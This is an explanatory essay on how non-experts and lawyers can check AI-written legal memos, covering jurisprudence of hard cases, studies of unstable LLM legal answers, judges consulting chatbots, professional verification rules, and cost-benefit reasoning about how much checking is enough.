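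Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing in his 1975 article "Hard Cases" that a judge's duty in a hard case is to discover what rights the parties already have. To show how a judge could do this, he imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman skill and patience, who works out the theory that best justifies all the statutes and precedents together and then decides the case by it. In his 1986 book *Law's Empire*, he described two tests for an interpretation. It has to fit the existing law well enough, and among the interpretations that do, it should be the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Hercules would ask how well each meaning of "discovery" fits the rest of the statute and the earlier decisions on late notice, and which meaning treats buyers and sellers more justly.

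In "Hard Cases", Dworkin denied that any mechanical procedure could prove the right answer, and he expected reasonable lawyers to disagree. In a later essay on whether hard cases have right answers, he rejected the assumption that a legal claim can be true only if someone can demonstrate it. He accepted that the arguments on each side could be equally strong, but thought this would be rare in a developed legal system.

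On Dworkin's theory the question has a right answer, but a checker who could not have written the memo cannot grade it against that answer. Dworkin gives the job of finding it to Hercules, an imaginary judge with superhuman ability. The theory does give the checker a reason to keep looking when competent lawyers disagree, because at least one of them has probably made a mistake that more of the law might reveal. On Hart's theory, their disagreement may only show that the law does not settle the question. The memo fails on either theory, because it leaves out the March date and the argument for it.

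### Asking the same question twenty times

An AI system that really works out what the law requires should give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this on 500 questions from federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. An AI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that the models being tested would be less likely to recognize the case.

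The researchers put each question to each model 20 times in identical words, using the settings that should make its output as predictable as possible. They counted a model as unstable on a question if it named different winners across the 20 runs. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

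A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one case, the models upheld or struck down a restriction on commercial speech depending on whether they thought it went further than necessary. A checker who saw only one of the two answers would probably have been satisfied with it.

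Stable answers were not much better at predicting the court's decision. GPT-4o matched the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, when a coin flip would score 50%. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions, and its overall rate of agreement implies that at least 186 of those answers went against the court. Consistency is therefore poor evidence that a model has forecast a decision correctly. The answers that went against the court were not necessarily wrong as law, since one of the three judges in each case also disagreed with the result, and the models saw only a short summary.

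Asking a model the same question repeatedly is also an unreliable way to find out whether the law is unsettled. Judges had disagreed about all 500 cases, but Claude's answers varied on only about one in ten. The three models were mostly unstable on different cases, and all three varied on only 24. That is about twice as many as expected by chance, so the variation seems to reflect the model more than the difficulty of the law.

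These models date from 2024, and their successors' answers may vary less. That would make the newer models more convenient to use, but it would give a checker even less warning that a question has no agreed answer.

### Changing the words

Small changes in a question's wording can matter more than repeating the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device damaged in a crash was a car accessory. They worded each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed that the loss was covered, and some asked whether the loss was *not* covered. A model applying the policy's terms should have reached the same conclusion about coverage each time.

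Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same result for all nine wordings. That figure understates how consistent the models would be in ordinary use. Most were small, several had no training in following instructions, and one of the wordings (which asked whether the model disagreed that the loss was not covered) would confuse many people. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same result for all nine wordings on only five of the 138 disputes, but for at least seven wordings on 125. Still, a party who wanted a particular answer could often have found a wording that produced it.

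Some models were stable because their answers did not depend on the facts. On the simplest version of the question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to a stopped clock, which is sometimes right by coincidence.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 ordinary English speakers who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority 83% of the time with the best possible cutoff for turning its probabilities into a yes or no. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered damage from water escaping from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the paint damage, but GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability.

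These people were not lawyers, and the majority's view is not the law. The comparison is still relevant because many US judges read statutes and contracts according to their ordinary meaning, and some judges and scholars have proposed using AI models as a source of evidence about that meaning.

### Comparing models with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier experiment behaved like GPT-4o, and changing the model's instructions did not make it act more like the judges.

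In a second experiment, judges had to decide which state's or country's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

The models did better at applying a settled rule correctly, but a checker who relies on them to forecast a human judge's decision would miss the effect of sympathy. Sympathy influenced the real judges, although 31 judges is a small sample for an experiment with four versions. For example, a seller who had dismissed the company's early complaints might fare worse in court than the rule on notice would suggest.

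Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes a passage in which Posner and Saran argue that judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, and that this is a strength. Dworkin might have said that such a judge was following the law's deeper principles. A disagreement between a model and a judge therefore does not establish which of them has read the law correctly.

### When the graders disagree

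Experts could grade the interpretations instead, but they disagree too. Measured rates of disagreement on questions like the meaning of "discovery" are hard to find, and the closest available figures come from easier tasks. Trained readers disagreed about 15% of the time in Magesh and colleagues' tests of research tools, and 19% of the time in Wang and colleagues' study of confidentiality agreements. They would probably disagree more often about which of two respectable interpretations was better.

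Judges disagree even after reading full arguments from both sides. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that about 13,000 federal appeals since 1950 would meet the conditions for their test, including a two-to-one split. Those conditions select hard cases, so the estimate does not show how often judges disagree in general.

*Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that if a question has several workable answers, anyone grading an AI's answer against a lawyer's has to evaluate the lawyer's answer as well, and a different answer from the model may be just as good. A single expert's disapproval of the memo's reading is therefore a reason to ask what the objection is, but it does not automatically make the reading wrong.

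Human experts who disagree with each other on one answer in seven can still be far better graders than an AI model that passes almost everything. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave GPT-4.1's paper 88 points out of 100, while the human examiners gave it 37. Their scores for style and language were close, but for legal content GPT-4o awarded 80 points and the examiners 30.

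### Should judges ask AI what words mean?

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024), a US federal appeals case, the parties argued over whether installing a ground-level trampoline was "landscaping". James Snell had insurance for landscaping work, and a child had been hurt on the trampoline. The court decided for the insurer on another ground, because Snell's insurance application had ruled out building playground equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping".

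Dictionaries had not helped much. Some definitions of "landscaping" required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it could be, and Google's Bard gave a similar but less definite answer.

Newsom supported consulting such models mainly because they are trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing, and ordinary meaning is about how people use words. The models also take account of context, cost little, and are far more practical than surveying the public. Newsom acknowledged that they make things up and may underrepresent people who write less online. Asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap. Newsom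 proposed using the models alongside dictionaries and other tools, and said a judge should never just apply a model's answer to the facts. On reflection, he thought only the general question about the word's meaning had been proper.

Lawyers might shop for a model or a wording that gives the answer they want. Newsom replied that they can already shop for dictionaries, and that judges should publish their questions and the answers they received. Disclosure helps, but it does not reveal the questions that someone tried first and discarded. The insurance experiment suggests that a few attempts would often be enough to get the desired answer.

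Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" meant. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required some tangible force. The court held that the rule on physical restraint applied to the defendant, who had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching anyone. The models' answers about ordinary meaning, though consistent, would have been a poor way to predict that decision.

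Newsom drew on the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who had proposed using language models to help read contracts, a method they call generative interpretation. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), object that its supporters have shown neither that the method gives reliable results nor that reliable results would measure legal meaning. They compare it to a survey that asks breakfast-cereal buyers how hot the sun is, which would not measure the sun's temperature even with an enormous sample and perfect procedures.

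Grimmelmann and colleagues tested the reliability of one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples. A couple's prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model gave "second" a 94.72% probability and "first" 0.68%. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to a later OpenAI model, it favored "first" by more than two to one.

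The later model's choice also depended on how its sentence began. It was twice as likely to choose "first" in "the ___ filing" and five times as likely to choose "second" in "the date of the ___ filing". Given two options, versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 mostly chose whichever came first. GPT-4 models were less affected by the order, but swapping the spouses' names cut how often they avoided answering from about 80% to 50%.

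In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded to the objection that nobody can tell whether such a method is correct. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which it would matter. They then asked members of the public, practicing lawyers and AI models to predict the hidden term from the rest of the contract. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, while lawyers were right 59% of the time and AI models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts, and their predictions shifted in the direction implied when the researchers changed a contract's other terms.

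This is much stronger evidence than agreement between models, because the contract contained an actual answer. But the models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. A model may therefore do worst for a client whose contract has unusual terms, although the models still beat every group of people on those contracts.

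The test also covers only terms that the parties agreed and wrote down. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could probably recover many terms that parties would have agreed to but never wrote down. This is plausible but harder to verify. They accept that there is no shared intention to recover where the parties deliberately left a disagreement unresolved. The test is even less relevant to the meaning of "discovery" in a statute, because the buyer and seller did not write the statute and a court may care about its purpose as much as its wording.

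Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts name the model in advance, so that lawyers can't shop for one after a dispute begins. This would remove one source of inconsistency, but Grimmelmann and colleagues note that an arbitrary choice of model can make results repeatable without giving anyone a better reason to believe them. The parties would at least have consented to the model, much as they might agree to accept an arbitrator's decision.

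Grimmelman and colleagues also argue that a court's authority comes from the reasoning a judge does, so a persuasive opinion is not enough. Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made a similar point when she adopted a senator's words that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (quoted in Legal Tech Monitor, 2026). According to Williams, New York's guidance lets judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This objection has less force for a company reading a memo in private, because the company exercises no public authority, though it still has to worry about whether the memo is reliable.

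Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, suggest that judges may consult AI most in hard cases, where they feel least certain and the models may be least reliable. Newsom consulted it after dictionaries had failed. An ordinary chat window makes this problem worse by showing one answer and hiding how much other answers would have varied. The three researchers recommend software that displays many answers side by side.

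### Tests a non-expert can run

A checker without legal training can still learn something about the memo's interpretation by testing how the AI system reaches it. Each test is better at exposing a weak answer than at confirming a good one.

The easiest check is to rephrase the question and ask it again in a new conversation, without the memo. The checker can ask whether the notice period began in March or September, reverse the order of the dates, and ask whether it did *not* begin in March. The checker can also ask once as the buyer and once as the seller. Three attempts are too few, because if a model answers September 70% of the time, three answers will all agree about 37% of the time, while ten will all agree only about 3% of the time. If the answers vary, the checker knows not to rely on any one of them. If they agree, the model may be repeating one answer regardless of the facts, or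 it may have learned one reading so thoroughly that it never mentions the other.

A more revealing test is to change one fact. Some changes, such as to the companies' names or the color of the compressor, should make no difference, while others should change the result. Suppose the maintenance log for March had read "compressor failing" instead of recording a temperature drift. Even on the memo's reading, the company would have known about the defect in March. A system that still answered "September" would not be applying the rule it had stated. Posner and Saran's experiment with sympathy and precedent used much the same method.

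A system can pass this test while applying the wrong rule without error. The checker also has to know which facts ought to matter, which is partly a legal question. A non-expert might assume that the buyer's size is irrelevant, but a court might expect a large commercial buyer to act more promptly than a family. If the answer changes unexpectedly, the checker should ask for the authority that makes the fact relevant and look it up before concluding that the system is wrong.

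The checker can also ask for the strongest contrary reading. This one-round debate directly addresses what the memo left out. For example, the checker could ask for the seller's best argument that the period began before September, with supporting authorities. The reply should include the March drift and the idea that a buyer ought to investigate. The checker can then audit the reply's citations and see whether the memo contains an answer to the argument.

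AI systems can write a fluent argument for almost anything, so a fluent argument against the memo's conclusion does not show that the question is open. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found nothing unsound in opposite answers to the same question, and a non-expert is unlikely to rank them any better. A weak argument against the memo is also little evidence that the memo is right, because the system may have missed the best argument or the case that supports it.

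The most demanding test is to apply the memo's interpretation to cases that courts have already decided. The checker writes the memo's rule in one sentence, such as "The period begins when the buyer learns the cause", and works out what result it would have produced in each case. This is a small version of Dworkin's question of whether an interpretation fits past decisions. An AI system can help read the cases, but its training data may include the outcomes, so the checker should compare its account with the courts' opinions.

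Only cases in which the buyer noticed the problem and learned its cause on different days can test the memo's reading of "discovery". Suppose the state's highest court has decided 12 cases on the statute, and the dates differed in only three. The other nine fit every reading, so the memo's reading could match all nine and still be wrong about those three. If the court counted from the first symptom in two of the three, the memo's reading is doubtful. The checker should include the controlling decision that the memo missed, and look at when the one-month delay began as well as how long it was.

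Even if the memo's rule fits all three cases, a later court could find a relevant difference between them and this one. Hart would expect earlier cases to leave some new disputes unsettled, and Dworkin treated fit as only part of the test. But the checker can now ask a lawyer, in a short call, why the court chose the date it did in the cases where the buyer saw the symptom first, and whether the same reason would apply to a drifting thermometer.

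## Deciding how much checking is enough

A call to a lawyer about the meaning of "discovery" costs money, and every other check at least takes time. At some point the company has to stop checking and decide whether to rely on the memo. Professional rules require lawyers to verify AI output but mostly let them decide how much checking is enough.

### What professional rules require

Much US guidance starts from Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers may check less if "prior experience" gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. In the opinion's example, a lawyer summarizing many long contracts first tries the tool on a few of them. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the rest. Mississippi's bar copied the passage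 on prior experience word for word, according to National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026). The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* also draws on the opinion and stresses that AI creates no new duties and leaves the lawyer fully responsible.

The Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to New York's court rules, in force since June 1. Its policy is that courts should not prohibit the use of AI in preparing court papers or require people to disclose it. The order also contains a model rule that courts may adopt, which requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper to review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Mondaq's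 *The More Things Change the More They Stay the Same* explains that the committee that proposed the rule did not regard this as a new duty, because New York's signature rules already required people to review what they file.

Under those older rules, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument. The model rule adds that the signer has done the review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated. A person without a lawyer certifies the same things.

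If the company's lawyer turned the memo into a brief and signed it, the non-existent case would make the certification false. The September start date would not, because it is a respectable argument. Omitting the controlling decision would not make the certification false either, because an omission fabricates nothing. New York's professional conduct rules require lawyers to disclose controlling authority directly against their client, but only if they know about it. A lawyer whose search never found the decision would not break that rule, though the search might have been incompetent. According to Williams, certifying a filing means taking personal responsibility for it, but does not establish that the signer was right to rely on the AI system.

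Lawyers elsewhere face similar duties, sometimes with harsher penalties. Yuvaraj's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) reports a UK judge's warning that lawyers might be criminally liable for giving a court false AI-generated information. That possibility makes a mistake more serious, but a lawyer still has to decide which checks are worth the effort.

### A rule for the next check

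A further check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

The first term is the chance that an error remains after the checks already made. The cost should include the time spent resolving false alarms. This table applies the rule to a citation in a brief and to the memo's reading of "discovery". All the figures are assumptions.

| Check | Chance of an error | Chance the check finds it | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost |
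|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one citation | 0.5% | 95% | $20,000 | $95 | $10 |
| Reread the memo's reading of "discovery" | 20% | 2% | $30,000 | $120 | $300 |
| Ask a specialist in sales law about it | 20% | 60% | $30,000 | $3,600 | $1,000 |

At $300 an hour, a two-minute citation lookup costs $10. If filing an invented citation would cost $20,000, including a fine and the work of repairing the brief, looking up every citation is worthwhile even if only one in 1,900 is invented. A lawyer therefore doesn't need an accurate error rate to decide to check them all.

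If nobody noticed the misreading, the company would spend $30,000 on a lawsuit it was going to lose. An hour of rereading is unlikely to prevent this, because someone who doesn't know sales law will almost never notice the mistake. The specialist costs more than three times as much as the rereading but is much better value.

If only $5,000 were at stake, the specialist's advice would have an expected benefit of $600, less than its $1,000 cost. A person with a small claim may therefore reasonably rely on a memo that a large company should pay someone to check. The rule is less helpful to a tenant facing eviction, who may have good reason to consult a specialist but be unable to afford one.

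Lawyers who consider only their own losses will check the wrong things. Courts fine lawyers for citing invented cases, but the client usually bears the loss when a lawyer relies on a misread doctrine. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it. The paper cites court orders, not measurements of how often lawyers check, and hundreds of lawyers have submitted filings with AI errors despite the threat of sanctions. But if sanctions do drive checking, lawyers will probably put more effort into checking citations than reasoning.

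Each clean check also reduces the value of the next one. Suppose specialists never object to a sound reading, and the first one approves the memo's. The chance that the reading is wrong then falls from 20% to about 9%. A second specialist who would catch 60% of the mistakes the first one missed is worth about $1,600, still more than the fee. One who would catch only 20% is worth about $550. The 20% figure is more realistic if both specialists learned the subject from the same books and cases.

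A checker could set a target level of confidence instead of comparing costs. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models the Predictive Value of Pass, which is how much confidence a successful partial check gives in the whole document. The model also gives the minimum checking needed to reach a chosen target. It predicts that the same amount of checking provides less assurance as documents get longer.

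Meeting a target for confidence that a memo is free of errors can require checking nearly every claim. Suppose half of all 120-claim memos contain exactly one false claim, the rest contain none, and the checker recognizes every false claim they read. If 20 randomly chosen claims pass, the chance that the memo is free of errors rises only from 50% to about 55%. Reaching 95% would require checking 114 claims, or 228 in a memo twice as long. A fixed target would also require as much checking for a $500 dispute as for one worth $5 million.

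### Whether checking uses up the time AI saves

Some lawyers doubt that AI is worth using once they count the cost of checking. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) defines the net value of AI in legal practice as the time and money it saves minus the cost of verifying its output. The paradox is that greater efficiency brings a greater need to verify, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj argues that lawyers must check everything because they have a duty not to mislead the court, AI models have no built-in connection to the facts, and nobody can fully inspect how the models reach an answer. In a shorter commentary, Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis.

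Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI system that does ten hours of legal research for a lawyer and returns 25 citations. Confirming that every case exists and supports its claim could take the lawyer eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes a case, which is reasonable for careful reading. But a lawyer doing the research by hand would also have to read the important cases, and the ten hours presumably include that. The example mainly shows that lawyers who use AI still need to read cases.

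*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, similarly argues that lawyers have always had to verify the work of junior colleagues and that Yuvaraj offers no timings to show that checking AI takes longer. It also objects that Yuvaraj's paper relies on dated studies of hallucination, gives too little attention to newer legal research tools, and overlooks how often people make mistakes. It contends that even a first draft of 60% quality saves meaningful time, but it offers no timings either.

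In a comment below the critique, a lawyer replied that establishing that an invented case does not exist can take a long time, a problem that textbooks and citators don't cause. With access to a complete database, this usually takes minutes. The lawyer's stronger objection is that someone also has to check what the AI system left out, and a faster draft doesn't shorten that search.

Interviews suggest that the right amount of checking depends on the task. Curl, in *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, spoke to ten lawyers at large US firms. One had asked a junior colleague to double-check an AI system's analysis because it was vital to the case, and the checking took more time than the AI had saved. But several lawyers liked using AI to revise emails, since they already knew what they wanted to say and could spot a bad change at once. Another described AI as good for "the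 first and last pass". It was less useful in between, when lawyers choose their arguments and need to have mastered the subject to control quality. Cybersecurity Law & Strategy (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to verify, from core legal work, which takes a lot.

The best measurements of time come from a randomized trial, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues' *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026). It ran from October 1 to November 4, 2024, according to its registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). It tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that used GPT-4o. Each law student had six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, two with each tool and two without AI. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the trial, and Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that the makers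 of both tools provided free access.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students finished five of six assignments faster with AI, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Law professors also gave the AI-assisted work better marks on four assignments. Productivity rose significantly on five assignments, with reported gains of 50% to 130%.

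These gains are evidence against the claim that AI's net value is usually negligible, but they leave out some of the time needed for checking. The students reported their own times, which included only the checking they chose to do, and they faced no risk of court sanctions. Their work still contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI. If AI shortens a four-hour assignment by a quarter, the lawyer has one hour for further checks before the saving disappears. That is enough time to look up 30 citations at two minutes each, but it may not be enough to find out whether the memo's interpretation of the law is wrong.

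The trial measured productivity as the average mark divided by the minutes spent. Accuracy was one of five marks, alongside analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, each from 1 to 7. A memo with the lowest mark for accuracy and the highest for everything else would average 5.8. The evidence on whether AI improved accuracy was mixed, so a large productivity gain could come mostly from faster, better-organized writing.

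The evidence supports a narrower version of the paradox. Checking can take up most of the time saved when a lawyer can verify the work only by redoing it, but many legal tasks are much easier to check than to do. Better tools can make this true of more tasks. One of Curl's lawyers asks the AI system for direct quotations and searches the source for them, which shortens the check without making the system more accurate.

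Yuvaraj's calculation also assumes that the user is a lawyer who could have done the work. A tenant who could not have done ten hours of legal research doesn't save ten hours by using AI. The tenant's alternative is to pay a lawyer or go without any analysis. AI can therefore be far more valuable to the tenant than to a lawyer, but it can also be harmful if it leads the tenant to ignore a deadline.

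### Testing the tool on past matters

A checker could check each document less thoroughly if they had good evidence that the tool behind it was reliable. Opinion 512 allows lawyers to rely on their experience with a tool as evidence, but National Law Review describes this as a weak basis. Its example is a lawyer who trusts a research tool because they have never seen it invent a case. The lawyer may not have looked up enough cases to notice.

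A test on past matters with known answers is more informative. A law firm could take 50 finished late-notice disputes, give the tool only the facts available at the start of each, and ask for a memo. Someone would then compare the memos with the completed files and count separately how many contained an invented case, left out an important decision or misread a rule. If none of the 50 memos had a particular defect, the true rate of that defect could still be as high as 6%.

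Testing the tool on finished disputes can measure omissions, which are very hard to detect in a single memo. By the end of a dispute, two sets of lawyers and perhaps a judge have searched for the relevant decisions, so the file shows what the memo should have found, except for any decision that everyone missed. On a disputed question such as the meaning of "discovery", comparing the memo with the court's ruling mainly tests how well the tool predicts rulings.

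The firm needs a separate error rate for each kind of task. Suppose a tool makes serious errors in 1% of 900 document summaries and 30% of 100 legal arguments. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, and someone who relied on that figure when checking an argument would badly underestimate the risk. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from many long ones. The lawyer might also take a tool adapted to one state's law and use it in another state. In both cases, the tool's earlier success would be weak evidence of how well it will do the new task.

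Even a good record can go out of date. AI companies change their models often, sometimes without changing the name. National Law Review points out that, between the test and the real work, the vendor may also alter the tool's search system, the software that reads documents or the settings. A firm therefore has to repeat the test after each change, but may not know when one happens.

The law changes too. John and colleagues found that AI models did well on established principles of Indian contract law but gave confident wrong answers about recent legislation, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. Those amendments reduced courts' discretion by making it the general rule that they order a party to perform a contract. A firm that tested a tool only on disputes from before 2018 could have recorded excellent results and then received outdated advice on its next case.

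Testing a tool on past matters can also make it look better than it is. If a court's opinion was in the model's training data, the model may repeat the result instead of working it out, and a tool with web access may look it up. The firm can reduce this problem by using disputes that ended after the model was trained, or unpublished settlements. But settlement files are confidential, so the firm has to be sure that the tool's provider will protect them.

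Opinion 512's contract example avoids some of these difficulties. The lawyer tests the tool on some of the contracts that need summarizing, and can do so on the same day as the real work. National Law Review objects that the opinion doesn't require a representative sample or consider how much harm a missed provision would do. Both objections are fair, because accurate summaries of 20 simple contracts reveal little about a contract with unusual terms, and a clause that lets the other side cancel when the company changes owners may be worth checking in every contract, however well the tool did in the test.

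Few outsiders have published tests of legal AI that a small firm or a person without a lawyer could use. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), the law professor Daniel Ho says "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform and what mistakes they make. Good tests are expensive, the best data are confidential, and every organization able to run the tests has its own incentives. Ho and colleagues suggest that a public body could do the testing, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for facial recognition. Testers with less money could concentrate on subjects such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot.

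### When rules put procedure in place of evidence

Williams reviewed New York's court rules, policies, bar reports and training materials on AI, and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. Other guidance tells legal aid organizations to set their own measures of success, including error rates, although these organizations have little money or technical expertise for the work. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available.

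Williams argues that without this evidence, institutions fall back on procedures such as written policies, training, pilot projects and human review. These are easy to document but may be weak evidence that a tool is reliable. For example, approval by the court system's technology division means that an AI tool is technologically safe for judges and staff to use, not that it is suitable for any particular legal task.

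In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations and later had to attend AI training. Williams faults the policy for not stating how much verification the tool and task required. But a lawyer doesn't need to know the tool's error rate to know that a cited case should exist, so a policy of opening every cited case could have worked if the lawyer had followed it.

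Williams's criticism matters more for expensive checks. The specialist is worth the fee, on the figures in the table, only if the chance of a misreading is above about 5.6%. Nobody has published a rate for how often current systems misread a rule like the one on late notice, so the company has to guess whether the chance is that high.

Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification costly:

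1. Decline the task.
2. Do the task without the AI tool.
3. Divide the task, and use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and the output can be verified.
4. Use the tool and verify everything, even if that means redoing the work.
5. Verify what is possible, accept the remaining risk and certify the document.

Some of these approaches may still leave the lawyer open to liability, and none of them involves relying on the tool without review.

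Dividing the task would suit the late-notice memo. The AI system could collect the dates and search for decisions, and a lawyer could decide what "discovery" means. But this option requires evidence of how reliable the system is on each part, which Williams finds is missing. For now, a lawyer would have to choose which parts to give the system mostly by how easy they are to check.

The fifth option is probably common because it fits an ordinary budget, but the lawyer accepts a risk that falls largely on the client. The lawyer should tell the client exactly what remains unchecked, for example that every cited case is real but nobody has researched whether the notice period began in March. The client can then decide whether to pay for that research before it sues.

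A tenant without a lawyer has fewer real choices. Declining the task may mean losing the case by default, working without AI may mean having no legal analysis, and verifying everything is beyond the tenant's ability. That leaves partial checking, in which the tenant can look up the citations for free and should save a short legal aid appointment, if one is available, for the legal question the case depends on.
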